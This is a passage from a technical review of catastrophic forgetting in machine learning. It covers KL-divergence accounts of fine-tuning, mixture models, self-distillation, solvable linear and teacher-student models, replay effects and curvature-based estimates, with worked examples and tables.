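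A probable reason is that five answers are only a tiny part of what the model might have written, so two passes over them can concentrate probability on those wordings, even though each was already likely. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same score on the new task. In tests on two Qwen2.5 models, letting the model write new answers at the start of every epoch gave at least about the same accuracy as ordinary SFT, with mild forgetting or none. This suggests that the training data need to be updated as the model changes, but not at every step.

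### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence can also describe the training itself, by comparing the model with the distribution it is supposed to learn. The order of the two then matters. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the key difference is which distribution the samples come from:

- Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), uses samples from the target. Minimising it is equivalent to SFT. The loss is high wherever the target often produces something that the model considers unlikely, so the model spreads out to cover everything in the data.
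- Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), uses samples from the model. Minimising it is equivalent to RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model. The loss is high wherever the model produces something that the target rarely would, so the model can settle on one part of the target and ignore the rest.

Reverse KL does not always make a model forget more than forward KL does, although one would expect it to because it allows the model to abandon old behaviour. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show when this expectation fails. Their target had two bell curves (Gaussians) on a line, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A model with a single bell curve had to leave the old position to reach the new one. By the time it covered 90% more of the new curve, it had lost 64 points of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 70 under reverse KL.

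The result changed when the model started with two bell curves of its own. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new position and left the old one nearly intact. Forward KL took probability away from the old curve to cover the new data sooner, and its overlap with the old curve fell by 12 points. However, forward KL used a learning rate of 0.15, while reverse KL used 0.01. At 0.01, forward KL did not learn the new task at all within the simulation.

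### A mixture of an old and a new mode

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-curve simulation into a theory. The model's distribution is a mixture of an old and a new mode,

*q* = β *q*_old + (1 − β) *q*_new

and the ideal result of training is *p* = α *p*_old + (1 − α) *p*_new. The model can forget in two ways. It can reduce β, the weight of the old mode, until it never produces the old behaviour. Or it can keep the weight but let the old mode drift, so that what it produces is no longer correct.

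The loss of weight is easiest to follow if the modes are so far apart that no output could come from both. With training data from the new mode only, the forward-KL loss is

KL(*p*_new ‖ *q*) = log[1/(1 − β)] + KL(*p*_new ‖ *q*_new)

The second term measures how well the model has learned the new mode, and the first depends only on β. A model that puts half its probability on old behaviour can give each new output only half the probability it otherwise would, which raises the loss by log 2, or 0.69 nats. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0 removes this extra loss, so training reduces β even if the model represents the old mode perfectly.

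For reverse KL with a target that includes the old mode, the corresponding term is β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log[(1 − β)/(1 − α)]. With α = 0.5, the two losses move in opposite directions as the old weight shrinks:

| Old weight β | Forward KL, new data only | Reverse KL, target half old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Collapse is complete only with unlimited training. If the model adjusts β through a logistic function, as in the analysis by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, β falls more slowly as it gets smaller. By their equation, going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about nine times as long as going from 0.5 to 0.1. A short fine-tuning run may therefore leave some of the old weight in place.

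For drift, they assume that both modes are Gaussians with equal covariance, meaning the same shape and spread around different centres. Under reverse KL, an old mode that is already correct moves only because the model or the target sometimes attributes an old output to the new mode. For the target, the probability of such a mistake is at most

½ · √[(1 − α)/α] · exp(−δ²/8)

where δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. With α = 0.5, the bound is 0.30 at a distance of 2, 0.07 at 4 and 0.0002 at 8. Well-separated skills should therefore hardly disturb each other. The collapse of the old weight under forward KL does not depend on the Gaussian assumption and holds for any two distinct modes.

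The result depends far more on the assumption that the reverse-KL target already includes the old mode, while the other method gets only new data. If the reverse-KL target contained only the new mode, and the modes did not overlap, any weight on the old mode would make the loss infinite, so this method would remove the old mode too. In this model, then, the old mode keeps its weight because the target includes it, whichever direction of KL is used.

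The assumption fits RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model, because the target is then built from that model. But the RL runs in *RL's Razor* had no such penalty, so the theory does not explain why they forgot so little. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the penalty usually changed little.

The mixture model also has no prompts. Its old and new modes share a single probability distribution, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. A language model has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt, so making one kind of mathematics answer more likely does not directly make correct history answers less likely. It can do so only through the shared weights, which the mixture model leaves out and the models in the next section include.

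### Two roles of replay

Replay works differently under the two objectives. Under forward KL, it changes the model's target. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old mode, the best weight on that mode is exactly λ. With 10% old data, a model that started with an old weight of 0.5 should end up at 0.1, so replay prevents complete loss but doesn't restore the original balance. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that adding old outputs to the model's own distribution while leaving the data unchanged only sets a floor, and training still removes as much of the old weight as it can.

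Under reverse KL, the target distribution already includes the old task's outputs, and replay makes them more likely to be sampled during training. Suppose the model's probability of producing an old-task output has shrunk to 0.01, and each training step uses 64 samples from the model. With probability 0.99⁶⁴, or 53%, a batch contains no old-task outputs, and the step trains only on the new task. If each sample instead has a 5% chance of being a replayed old example, this probability falls to 2%. Reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same as it was without replay.

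Neither result gives the amount of pretraining data that a real language model needs, because nobody can determine β from its weights. A related experiment used text that the model generated itself. In *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?*, Fu, Katevas and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer search queries with document identifiers made of newly added tokens. Within 25 training updates, Qwen3-0.6B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose from 31.69 to 6,956.

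The proposed remedy has the model also continue ordinary text prompts during the same training. On these continuations, a forward-KL penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Qwen3-0.6B had a final perplexity of 88 with the penalty and about 54,000 without it. It retrieved the right document among its first ten results 63.5% of the time with the penalty and 63.9% without. Across three models and two datasets, the penalty reduced the drift on Wikipedia text by 81% to 94%. Since the penalty acts on almost the same quantity as the test, this reduction shows only that text prediction was preserved, and other skills such as mathematics could still have suffered.

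### Self-distillation fine-tuning

RL needs a way to score answers, but for many tasks developers have only example answers, or demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses demonstrations for on-policy training. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher is given the question, a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way, while the student is given only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in that answer. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

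SDFT relies on a teacher that is both competent and close to the original model. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the examples alone and all of them with a demonstration. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. When one model learned three tasks in sequence, SDFT preserved its performance on earlier tasks, whereas with SFT its performance on each task fell as soon as training moved to the next.

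In their mixture analysis of SDFT, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that the student converges to whatever balance of old and new behaviour the demonstrations induce in the teacher. If the teacher gives old behaviour a weight of 0.3, so will the student. A poor teacher therefore limits how much old behaviour the method can preserve.

SDFT was derived as a reverse-KL method, but its developers got the best performance with forward KL, still computed on answers the student had written. Forward KL usually comes with outside data, as in SFT, and reverse KL with the model's own data, as in RL. The success of forward KL on the student's own answers suggests that the source of the data matters more than the direction of the divergence. A follow-up, *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), extends the approach to small models and uses a frozen copy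 of the original model to rewrite each demonstration in its own words.

### Model size

*RL's Razor* also includes a test of whether larger models avoid the trade-off, using SFT on the chemistry questions with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better scores on the old benchmarks, but every model's scores had dropped substantially by the time it reached high accuracy in chemistry.

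This seems to conflict with the finding by Harmon and colleagues that larger Qwen2.5 models forgot less during instruction training, but the two studies measured forgetting differently. Harmon and colleagues compared finished models without matching how much each had learned, while the chemistry test tracked scores on old tasks at each level of new-task accuracy. Three sizes and one task are too few to fit a scaling law, a formula that would predict forgetting from model size and the amount of training.

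### Results that do not fit the KL account

Chen and colleagues tested the KL predictor on their own smaller models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. In the table, each cell gives the KL divergence from the starting model, followed by the drop on other tasks in percentage points:

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
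| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as the KL account predicts. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the higher divergence forgot less in four of the six rows, although in one of these the difference was only about a point. The divergences also aren't comparable across tasks. Llama had a divergence of 70.6 on Countdown under GRPO and forgot nothing, while Qwen had a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU under Self-SFT and lost 14 points.

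The correlation may be weak partly because it pools tasks whose divergences differ in scale, and each estimate rests on only 100 examples. Neither point explains why the order reverses within a single task. For now, divergence from the starting model reliably separates RL from SFT but is a poor way to rank versions of SFT by how much they forget.

RL does not always keep a model close to its starting point. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They proved that if the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning text can drift without limit from human language while the reward keeps rising. Under SFT the drift is limited because the training text is fixed. They measured distance from human language, not from the starting model, but a model that starts out writing ordinary prose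 would have to move away from its starting point to drift this far.

The proof covers every training run in which the reward never falls, including runs that no real algorithm would produce, so it does not contradict the tendency of on-policy training to find nearby solutions. In their experiments, though, Sullivan and Koller found more drift under RL than under SFT when the starting model could not already produce the reasoning the task required.

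The formula for discarded answers suggests why novel tasks are different. The smallest KL divergence of an always-correct policy from the starting policy is minus the natural logarithm of the starting success rate. This is 0.22 nats for a model that succeeds 80% of the time, but 6.9 nats for one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, reverse KL also began to damage the old mode once the new target was far enough from anything the model already produced.

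## Deriving forgetting in models simple enough to solve

To predict how much learning a new task will damage performance on an old one, researchers have to calculate how much the weights must change for the new task and how much of that change alters the outputs on the old one. In some models they can calculate both exactly. The simplest is linear regression, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

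### Linear regression

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study linear models that learn a sequence of tasks by gradient descent, without replay or weight protection. They assume that each task leaves some directions of the weights undetermined, that training on each task continues until the fit is perfect, and that a single set of weights, *w*\*, would solve all the tasks.

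Many sets of weights fit the current task, and gradient descent ends at the set closest to its starting point. It therefore moves the weights only along the inputs of that task. If *e* = *w*\* − *w* is the error that remains in the weights, training removes the part of *e* that lies along the new inputs and keeps the rest:

*e*_after = *P* *e*_before

The matrix *P* projects onto the directions that the new task does not constrain. The loss on an old example with input *x* is then (*x* · *e*_after)².

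A two-dimensional example shows the consequences. Let each task consist of one input of length 1, with an angle θ between the two inputs, and let the weights start at zero:

1. Task 1 has the input (1, 0), and the true solution is (*a*, *b*). Training sets the first weight to *a* and leaves the other at 0, because task 1 does not depend on it. The remaining error is (0, *b*).
2. Task 2 has the input (cos θ, sin θ). The model's output is off by *b* sin θ, so training adds *b* sin θ times this input to the weights.
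3. This changes the first weight by *b* sin θ cos θ. Task 1 depends only on that weight, so its loss rises from zero to *b*² sin²θ cos²θ.

For a given *b*, the loss is zero at 0°, 0.1875*b*² at 30°, 0.25*b*² at 45°, and zero again at 90°. At small angles, the model already answers task 2 almost correctly, so it hardly changes. At large angles it changes a lot, but in a direction that hardly affects task 1. The loss is greatest in between, where the change is fairly large and much of it affects task 1.

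The two-weight model in the first section is a 45° case, since its inputs were (1, 1) and (1, 0). Its *b*² was 0.5 and its old input had a squared length of 2, so the formula gives a loss of 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.25. This equals the square of the drop in output from 1 to 0.5.

Tasks with many examples have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one task's inputs and any direction in the other's. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Evron and colleagues prove that two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. The tasks may therefore share some directions completely if their remaining directions are perpendicular. This agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that image networks forget most when tasks are moderately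 similar.

### Repeated, cyclic and random orders

If two tasks alternate, each round removes more of the remaining error. After *k* periods of training, counting both tasks, Evron and colleagues show that forgetting is at most

½ · max (cos²θ)^(*k*−1) · sin²θ

with the maximum over the non-zero principal angles. They define forgetting as the average loss over all the tasks seen, which explains the factor of ½, and scale the problem so that the loss cannot exceed 1. For a single angle, the bound gives these values:

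| Angle | Each task once | Each task 5 times | Each task 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.0007 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 | Practically 0 |

After one round, the pair at 45° is much worse. After five rounds, the more similar pair is worse, because each projection removes little of its error. In general, the worst angle satisfies sin²θ = 1/*k*, so it falls from 45° after one round to about 18° after five. Any claim about which level of similarity causes the most forgetting is therefore incomplete without the number of times the tasks recur.

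When tasks are not repeated, forgetting can be almost total. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which most tasks resemble the first, and later ones turn away from it in small steps. These steps change the direction of the error but barely shrink it. Ninety steps of 1° leave about 97% of its squared length, whereas a single step of 90° would remove it. At the end, the error lies in a direction that affects performance on nearly all the earlier tasks.

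If a fixed set of tasks recurs, forgetting eventually shrinks towards zero. For *T* tasks in a repeating cycle, forgetting after *k* periods is at most *T*²/√*k*. For tasks drawn at random, expected forgetting is at most 9(*d* − *r*)/*k*, where *d* is the number of weights and *r* is the average number of directions that a task constrains. These bounds can take many periods to become useful. With ten tasks, *T*²/√*k* does not fall below 1, the largest possible forgetting, until after 10,000 periods, or a thousand full cycles. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) notes that later work removed the dependence on the number of weights from the bound for random orders.

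A model can forget little without having found *w*\*. If two tasks are nearly aligned, the weights can approach the joint solution arbitrarily slowly, yet the loss on both tasks stays small because neither loss depends much on the remaining error in the weights.

### Networks with fixed features

The linear analysis extends to lazy networks because they behave like linear models whose features are the first derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The dot product of two inputs' features, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much training on one input changes the output on the other.

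Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used these features to derive an exact expression for forgetting. With one later task, the squared change in the old outputs is

‖*U*Σ · *O* · *Mỹ*‖²

Here *U*Σ describes the old task's features, including how strongly they vary in each direction. The overlap matrix *O* compares the main directions of the two tasks, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. The vector *ỹ* contains the errors on the new task before training, and *M* converts them into the required weight change. If several tasks follow, their effects add up before squaring, so one task can undo damage caused by another.

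Doan and colleagues conclude from this expression that forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned, which seems to contradict the peak at intermediate angles. Evron and colleagues attribute the conflict to a loose upper bound, which multiplies the largest overlap by the size of the errors on the new task as if the two were independent. In the two-dimensional example, the overlap is cos θ and the error is *b* sin θ, so the error vanishes as the overlap becomes complete.

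Doan and colleagues' conclusion can still be right for tasks whose labels conflict. Suppose that both inputs have length 1, task 1 has the label 1, and task 2 has the label *y*₂. Starting from zero weights, the loss on task 1 after both tasks is cos²θ (*y*₂ − cos θ)²:

| Angle | Task 2 also has the label 1 | Task 2 has the label −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 4 |
| 30° | 0.01 | 2.61 |
| 60° | 0.06 | 0.56 |
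| 90° | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting peaks at intermediate alignment when the two tasks' labels match, but when the labels are opposite it keeps rising until alignment is complete and the second task reverses the first. Evron and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that a single solution of limited size fits both tasks. Whether similar inputs protect an old task therefore depends on whether they should produce similar outputs.

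The overlap matrix also suggests a remedy. Orthogonal gradient descent stores the features of old examples and removes any part of an update that lies along them, so the model's outputs on those examples stay the same. The method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato uses the gradients of the old losses instead. Doan and colleagues point out that these gradients shrink as the fit improves, so well-learned tasks have less influence on which updates the method blocks.

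### One hidden layer that learns its features

A model with fixed features cannot avoid interference by building new features for a new task. The smallest model that can build them has one hidden layer with trainable weights. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, analysed such a network with a method from statistical physics. A fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a student network learns to reproduce the labels. A different teacher provides the labels for the second task. The student keeps its hidden layer but uses a new readout for this task, so the setup assumes that the current task is known.

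The student sees a fresh input at every step, so it cannot profit from memorising examples. When the number of inputs *D* is very large, its average error depends on only a few numbers, namely its readout weights and the overlaps between the weights of the various hidden units. For the overlap *r* between a student unit and a teacher unit, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Write down how one step of gradient descent changes the student unit's weights.
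2. Take the dot product with the teacher unit's weights to find the change in *r*, which is of order 1/*D*.
3. Let *D* grow, so that many tiny random changes average out into a smooth curve. With time τ measured as steps divided by *D*, this gives

d*r*/dτ = −α *h* ⟨*g*′(λ) Δ ρ⟩

where α is the learning rate, *h* is the student unit's readout weight, *g*′ is the slope of its activation function, and Δ is the student's error. The inputs to the student and teacher units are λ and ρ, and the brackets denote an average over random inputs. That average depends only on the same overlaps and readout weights, so the equations for all of them form a closed system that a computer can solve. The solutions matched simulated networks with 10,000 inputs.

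Lee and colleagues solved the equations for a student with two hidden units and teachers with one unit each, so the student had room for both tasks. The student forgot little when the teachers' hidden weights were identical or perpendicular, and forgot the most when they were moderately similar. Similarity sped up the first stage of learning the second task, but most students then got stuck on a plateau, and only those with nearly perpendicular tasks went on to learn the second task fully. The same student would have learned it without difficulty if it had started from random weights.

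Two tasks can be similar in their hidden features or in their readout. Sorting digits by whether they are odd or even and sorting them by whether they exceed 4 can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles needs different features but could use the same readout. Lee and colleagues varied the two kinds of similarity separately in much wider networks, using simulations because the small set of equations no longer applied. Forgetting had its lowest peak when the features were perpendicular and the readouts identical, but it was lowest at the end of training when both were identical. Relearning an identical task did some damage at first, which further training repaired. A study that tests for forgetting only once can therefore rank the same pairs of tasks differently depending on when it tests.

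### Reusing a unit or activating a spare one

The equations predict a peak at intermediate similarity but do not by themselves explain it. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism. After the first task, one of the student's two units has specialised in that task, while the other is almost inactive. If the second task is different, it would be best to leave the specialised unit unchanged and train the spare one. Gradient descent does roughly this when the tasks are perpendicular. When they are identical, it reuses the specialised unit, which does little lasting harm because the unit is already right for both tasks.

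At intermediate similarity, gradient descent partly reuses the specialised unit and partly activates the spare one. The specialised unit already responds somewhat usefully to the new task, so training adjusts it, which damages performance on the old task. The solved equations support this account. When the tasks were more similar, the specialised unit changed faster after the switch and the spare unit became active more slowly. But reuse also did less damage as similarity increased, so the damage is greatest at intermediate similarity, where reuse is already common and still harmful.

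The same researchers looked for the trade-off in real images by training a two-layer network on pairs of Fashion-MNIST classification tasks. They varied the similarity of the two tasks by blending them, much as Ramasesh and colleagues had done. They then measured the importance of each hidden unit by switching it off and recording the rise in error. One or two units accounted for most of the performance on the first task, and the more similar the tasks were, the more important those units tended to remain for the second.

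This supports the idea that similarity encourages reuse, but it is weaker evidence that reuse causes the peak in forgetting. Blending again mixes similarity with something like replay, and the networks were very small. The paper acknowledges that the trade-off in larger networks might involve groups of units instead of single ones.

The mechanism also predicts that elastic weight consolidation, a form of weight protection, will push the student towards activating its spare unit. In the simulations, reducing forgetting took a stronger penalty for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones, as expected if similar tasks favour reuse more strongly. With a very strong penalty, forgetting was low and roughly equal at almost every level of similarity.

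### Conflict between tasks in deep networks

Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, extend the theory to networks with many layers. They consider all the weights that fit the current task, rather than following gradient descent step by step, and give higher probability to weights that are small and close to the previous ones. A parameter λ controls the preference for staying close. At λ = 0 the network keeps no memory of earlier tasks, and as λ grows without limit, its weights change only as much as they must to fit the new task.

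For a network with one readout shared by all tasks, the theory is exact when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. In a simplified version with fixed features and the smallest possible changes, forgetting of the first task after the second is

*F* = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

The two γ values are order parameters, the physics term for a few summary quantities that determine how a large system behaves. The relevant-feature similarity γ_RF measures how much the features that matter for each task's outputs are ones that both tasks use. The rule similarity γ_rule measures how similarly the two tasks use those shared features. *F* is the squared error on the old training examples divided by the squared size of their labels.

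If two tasks share inputs and labels, both quantities are 1 and nothing is forgotten. If they share inputs but their labels are unrelated, γ_rule is 0 and *F* is 2. If the labels are reversed, γ_rule is −1 and *F* is 4. For two tasks of one example each, the formula reproduces every entry in the table of matching and opposite labels above, so it covers both the peak that Evron and colleagues found and the steady rise that Doan and colleagues described.

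Shan and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of tasks made from CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which let them control how many images the tasks shared, how many of those mattered, and how many labels changed. The difference γ_RF − γ_rule, which they call conflict, accurately predicted forgetting. Input overlap alone did not predict it accurately, so measures of task similarity that ignore the labels, such as a comparison of the images, are poor predictors of forgetting in this setting.

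Pairs with the same conflict could still behave differently in long sequences. Forgetting of the first task followed a curve that rose quickly and then levelled off,

*F*(*t*) ≈ *F*_max (1 − e^(−(*t*−1)/τ))

where *t* is the number of tasks learned. Among sequences with little initial forgetting, similar tasks reached their plateau soon, while dissimilar tasks kept accumulating damage for longer. In one such comparison, the dissimilar sequence ended with the greater loss, so an experiment with only two tasks would have missed the difference.

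The theory also predicts that deeper networks forget less after one new task, because depth reduces the conflict between tasks. Calculations for networks of one to nine hidden layers showed this on every benchmark sequence. The advantage shrank over long sequences, because forgetting accumulated for longer in deep networks. But Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that depth made little difference or increased forgetting. Both results can hold, because the theory describes infinitely wide networks, whose features hardly change. In ordinary networks, extra depth also increases feature learning, which can cause forgetting.

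### No forgetting, but no learning either

A separate readout for each task removes most of this conflict. If the network is wide enough, it can leave its hidden layer unchanged and train only the new readout. To study what happens when width is limited, Shan and colleagues let the number of examples and the number of hidden units grow together at a fixed ratio, which they call the load. They worked out the case of two tasks and one hidden layer, again with the smallest changes to the hidden weights that fit the new task. The behaviour falls into three regimes with sharp boundaries, or phase transitions:

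| Examples per hidden unit | Change in the hidden layer | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | No forgetting | Generalises, but increasingly badly as the ratio nears 1 |
| From 1 to the critical load | Only changes that the old readout ignores | No forgetting | Fits its training examples but fails completely on new ones |
| Above the critical load | Changes that affect the old readout | Partial forgetting | Generalises |

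The critical load is 1/γ_sim², where γ_sim is a third measure of similarity that combines inputs and rules. For similar tasks with γ_sim = 0.84, a network with 1,000 hidden units enters the last regime at about 1,400 examples per task. With γ_sim = 0.52, it needs about 3,700. If γ_sim is zero or negative, the network never enters that regime, however much data it has.

In the middle regime, the network would get a perfect forgetting score despite learning nothing useful about the new task. This is an extreme form of the intransigence that Chaudhry and colleagues measure. It arises because the theory puts no limit on the preference for small changes, so the theory describes very strong weight protection better than ordinary fine-tuning.

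### Bounds for gradient descent with finite networks and data

The exact solutions rely on limits such as infinite width or an endless supply of fresh data. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly gives up exactness to cover finite networks, finite datasets and realistic training. It yields upper bounds on forgetting, and the actual forgetting may be far below them.

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer and quadratic activation functions. The readout weights are fixed. In each task, one class occupies two clusters at opposite corners of a square and the other class occupies the remaining corners, so no straight line can separate them. Different tasks use perpendicular directions. The increase in the training loss of an old task after *K* later ones is at most of the order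 of

η*T*√*K*/(*d*√*n*) + η*T*√*K*/*d*² + η²*T*²*K*²/√*m*

up to logarithmic factors, where η is the learning rate, *T* the number of steps per task, *n* the number of examples per task, *d* the number of inputs and *m* the width. The first term shrinks with more data, because the noise in the examples averages out and no longer pushes the weights in directions that earlier tasks use. The last shrinks with width. All three grow with training time, so the guarantee depends on stopping early.

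Taheri and colleagues show that forgetting on both training and test data vanishes as the number of inputs *d* grows, if the number of examples *n* is about *d*²*K* for *K* tasks, the number of training steps *T* is about *d*² and the network width *m* is about *d*⁸*K*⁴. For ten inputs and two tasks, that means 200 examples, 100 steps and a width of 1.6 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof does not show that the network must be this wide. It also keeps the network in the lazy regime, so the result cannot explain how units are reused and activated in the teacher-student model.

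Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, do not assume a particular network. They split the rise in an old task's expected loss on new data into three parts:

- The rise in loss on the old training examples.
- The gap between training loss and expected loss immediately after the old task.
- The same gap after all later tasks.

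They bound the two gaps through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss would change if someone replaced a single training example. For the rise in training loss, they extend the one-step approximation from the section on tasks and networks. If the slope of the loss never exceeds *G* and its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, one step satisfies

change in old loss ≤ −η ∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new + ½βη²*G*²

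Summed over training, the first term shows whether the old and new gradients pointed the same way, and the last depends on the squared learning rates. Zheng and colleagues compare three schedules with the same initial rate. Over a second task of 1,000 steps, the sum of the squared rates, divided by the square of the initial rate, is 1,000 if the rate stays constant, at most 2 if it starts high and decays within each task, and at most 0.0005 if it keeps decaying from one task to the next.

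These figures do not show that continuous decay is best, because a network whose learning rate is almost zero also learns almost nothing new. Many networks also violate the assumed condition on the gradient, because their units output zero for every negative input and so have a kink at zero. For non-convex losses, which include those of deep networks, the bounds on the two gaps cover only the decaying schedules.

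In online continual learning, the model sees each example only once. Cao, Cheng and Shen analyse this case for convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training could get stuck. They measure forgetting by how far the weights move from the best weights for an old task, rather than by the loss on that task. Their bound on forgetting never decreases as the best weights for two tasks get further apart, so it cannot reproduce a peak at intermediate similarity, as they acknowledge.

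Their results on task order need similar caution. When the losses curve upwards everywhere by at least a rate μ, the influence of earlier errors on the bound is multiplied at each task by

*q* = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ

where γ is the learning rate and *n* the number of examples. If *q* is below 1, the bound is lowest when similar tasks are far apart in the sequence; otherwise it is lowest when they are close together. With γμ = 0.01, the advice reverses at 138 examples per task. But the factor of 4 comes from the inequalities in the proof, not from the learning process, so nobody should expect a real network to change its behaviour at that point.

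The amount of data seems to have opposite effects in two of these studies. More examples lower the bound of Taheri and colleagues, but in Cao and colleagues' neural network experiments, less data per task went with better backward transfer. This could be because Taheri and colleagues can add examples without adding training steps, whereas in a single pass every extra example is also an extra step away from the old solution.

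### How replay can increase forgetting

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan showed that replay protects old behaviour in the mixture model of the previous section as soon as old samples enter the training data. That protection is not certain in models with shared weights. Cao and colleagues report that replay can even increase forgetting in linear models with more weights than examples, a result they credit to *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh et al., 2025).

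A model with three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1, 1). Task 1 has two examples, with the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and training from zero gives the weights (1, 1, 0). Task 2 has the input (2, 1, 1), which should give 4, but the model's output is 3. It can now train on task 2 with or without stored examples:

| Replayed from task 1 | Final weights | Loss on task 1, both examples |
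|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.33, 1.17, 0.17) | 0.14 |
| The first example | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Both examples | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

Without replay, the model corrects its output mainly by changing the first weight, which has the largest effect on the new task, so the total change is small. Replaying the first example holds that weight in place. The other two weights then have to change more, which raises the loss on the example that wasn't replayed. The weights still end up closer to the true solution than without replay, but the loss on the old task is higher.

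Replaying a single example can also reduce forgetting. If the new input were (2, 1, 3), replaying the same old example would lower the loss on task 1 from 0.23 to 0.09, because training could then make most of the change in the third weight, which task 1 does not use. The outcome depends on which examples the developer stores and how much freedom the new task leaves the weights, so an average over many tasks could hide cases where replay does harm.

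Even unlimited replay can work poorly when tasks are moderately similar. *Maslow's Hammer* simulates a student that trains on one example from the first teacher for every example from the second. Replay worked very well when the tasks were nearly identical or perpendicular, but at intermediate similarity the student did worse on the first task than with elastic weight consolidation. Resetting the student to random weights and training it on both tasks together gave lower errors on both than continuing from the solution to the first. In that range, the difficulty came from the student's starting weights rather than a lack of old data.

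## Explaining forgetting by the curvature of the old task's loss

The solvable models give exact answers, but only for networks much simpler than those used in practice. For a real network, researchers can estimate forgetting from how far and in which direction the new task moved the weights, and how sharply the old task's loss rises in that direction.

### The second-order estimate

Let *w* be the weights at the end of the old task and Δ the change that the new task makes to them. For a small change, the old loss is approximately

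*L*_old(*w* + Δ) ≈ *L*_old(*w*) + ∇*L*_old(*w*) · Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ

where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss at *w*. If training on the old task reached a minimum, the gradient there is zero and the middle term disappears. The curvature along Δ, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) defines it, is κ = Δᵀ*H*Δ / ‖Δ‖². The rise in the old loss is then

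forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

or half the squared length of the weight change times the curvature along it.

The Hessian has as many perpendicular principal directions as the network has weights, each with its own curvature. κ is the average of these curvatures, weighted by the share of Δ's squared length that lies in each direction. Take a network with 1,000 weights whose old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of the other 999. A weight change of length 0.1 can then have very different effects:

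| Direction of the change | Curvature along it | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the sharp direction | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| Random (average) | 0.11 | 0.00055 |
| A tenth of the squared length in the sharp direction | 10.0 | 0.050 |
| Entirely in the sharp direction | 100 | 0.5 |

The third change does 91 times as much damage as a random one of the same length.

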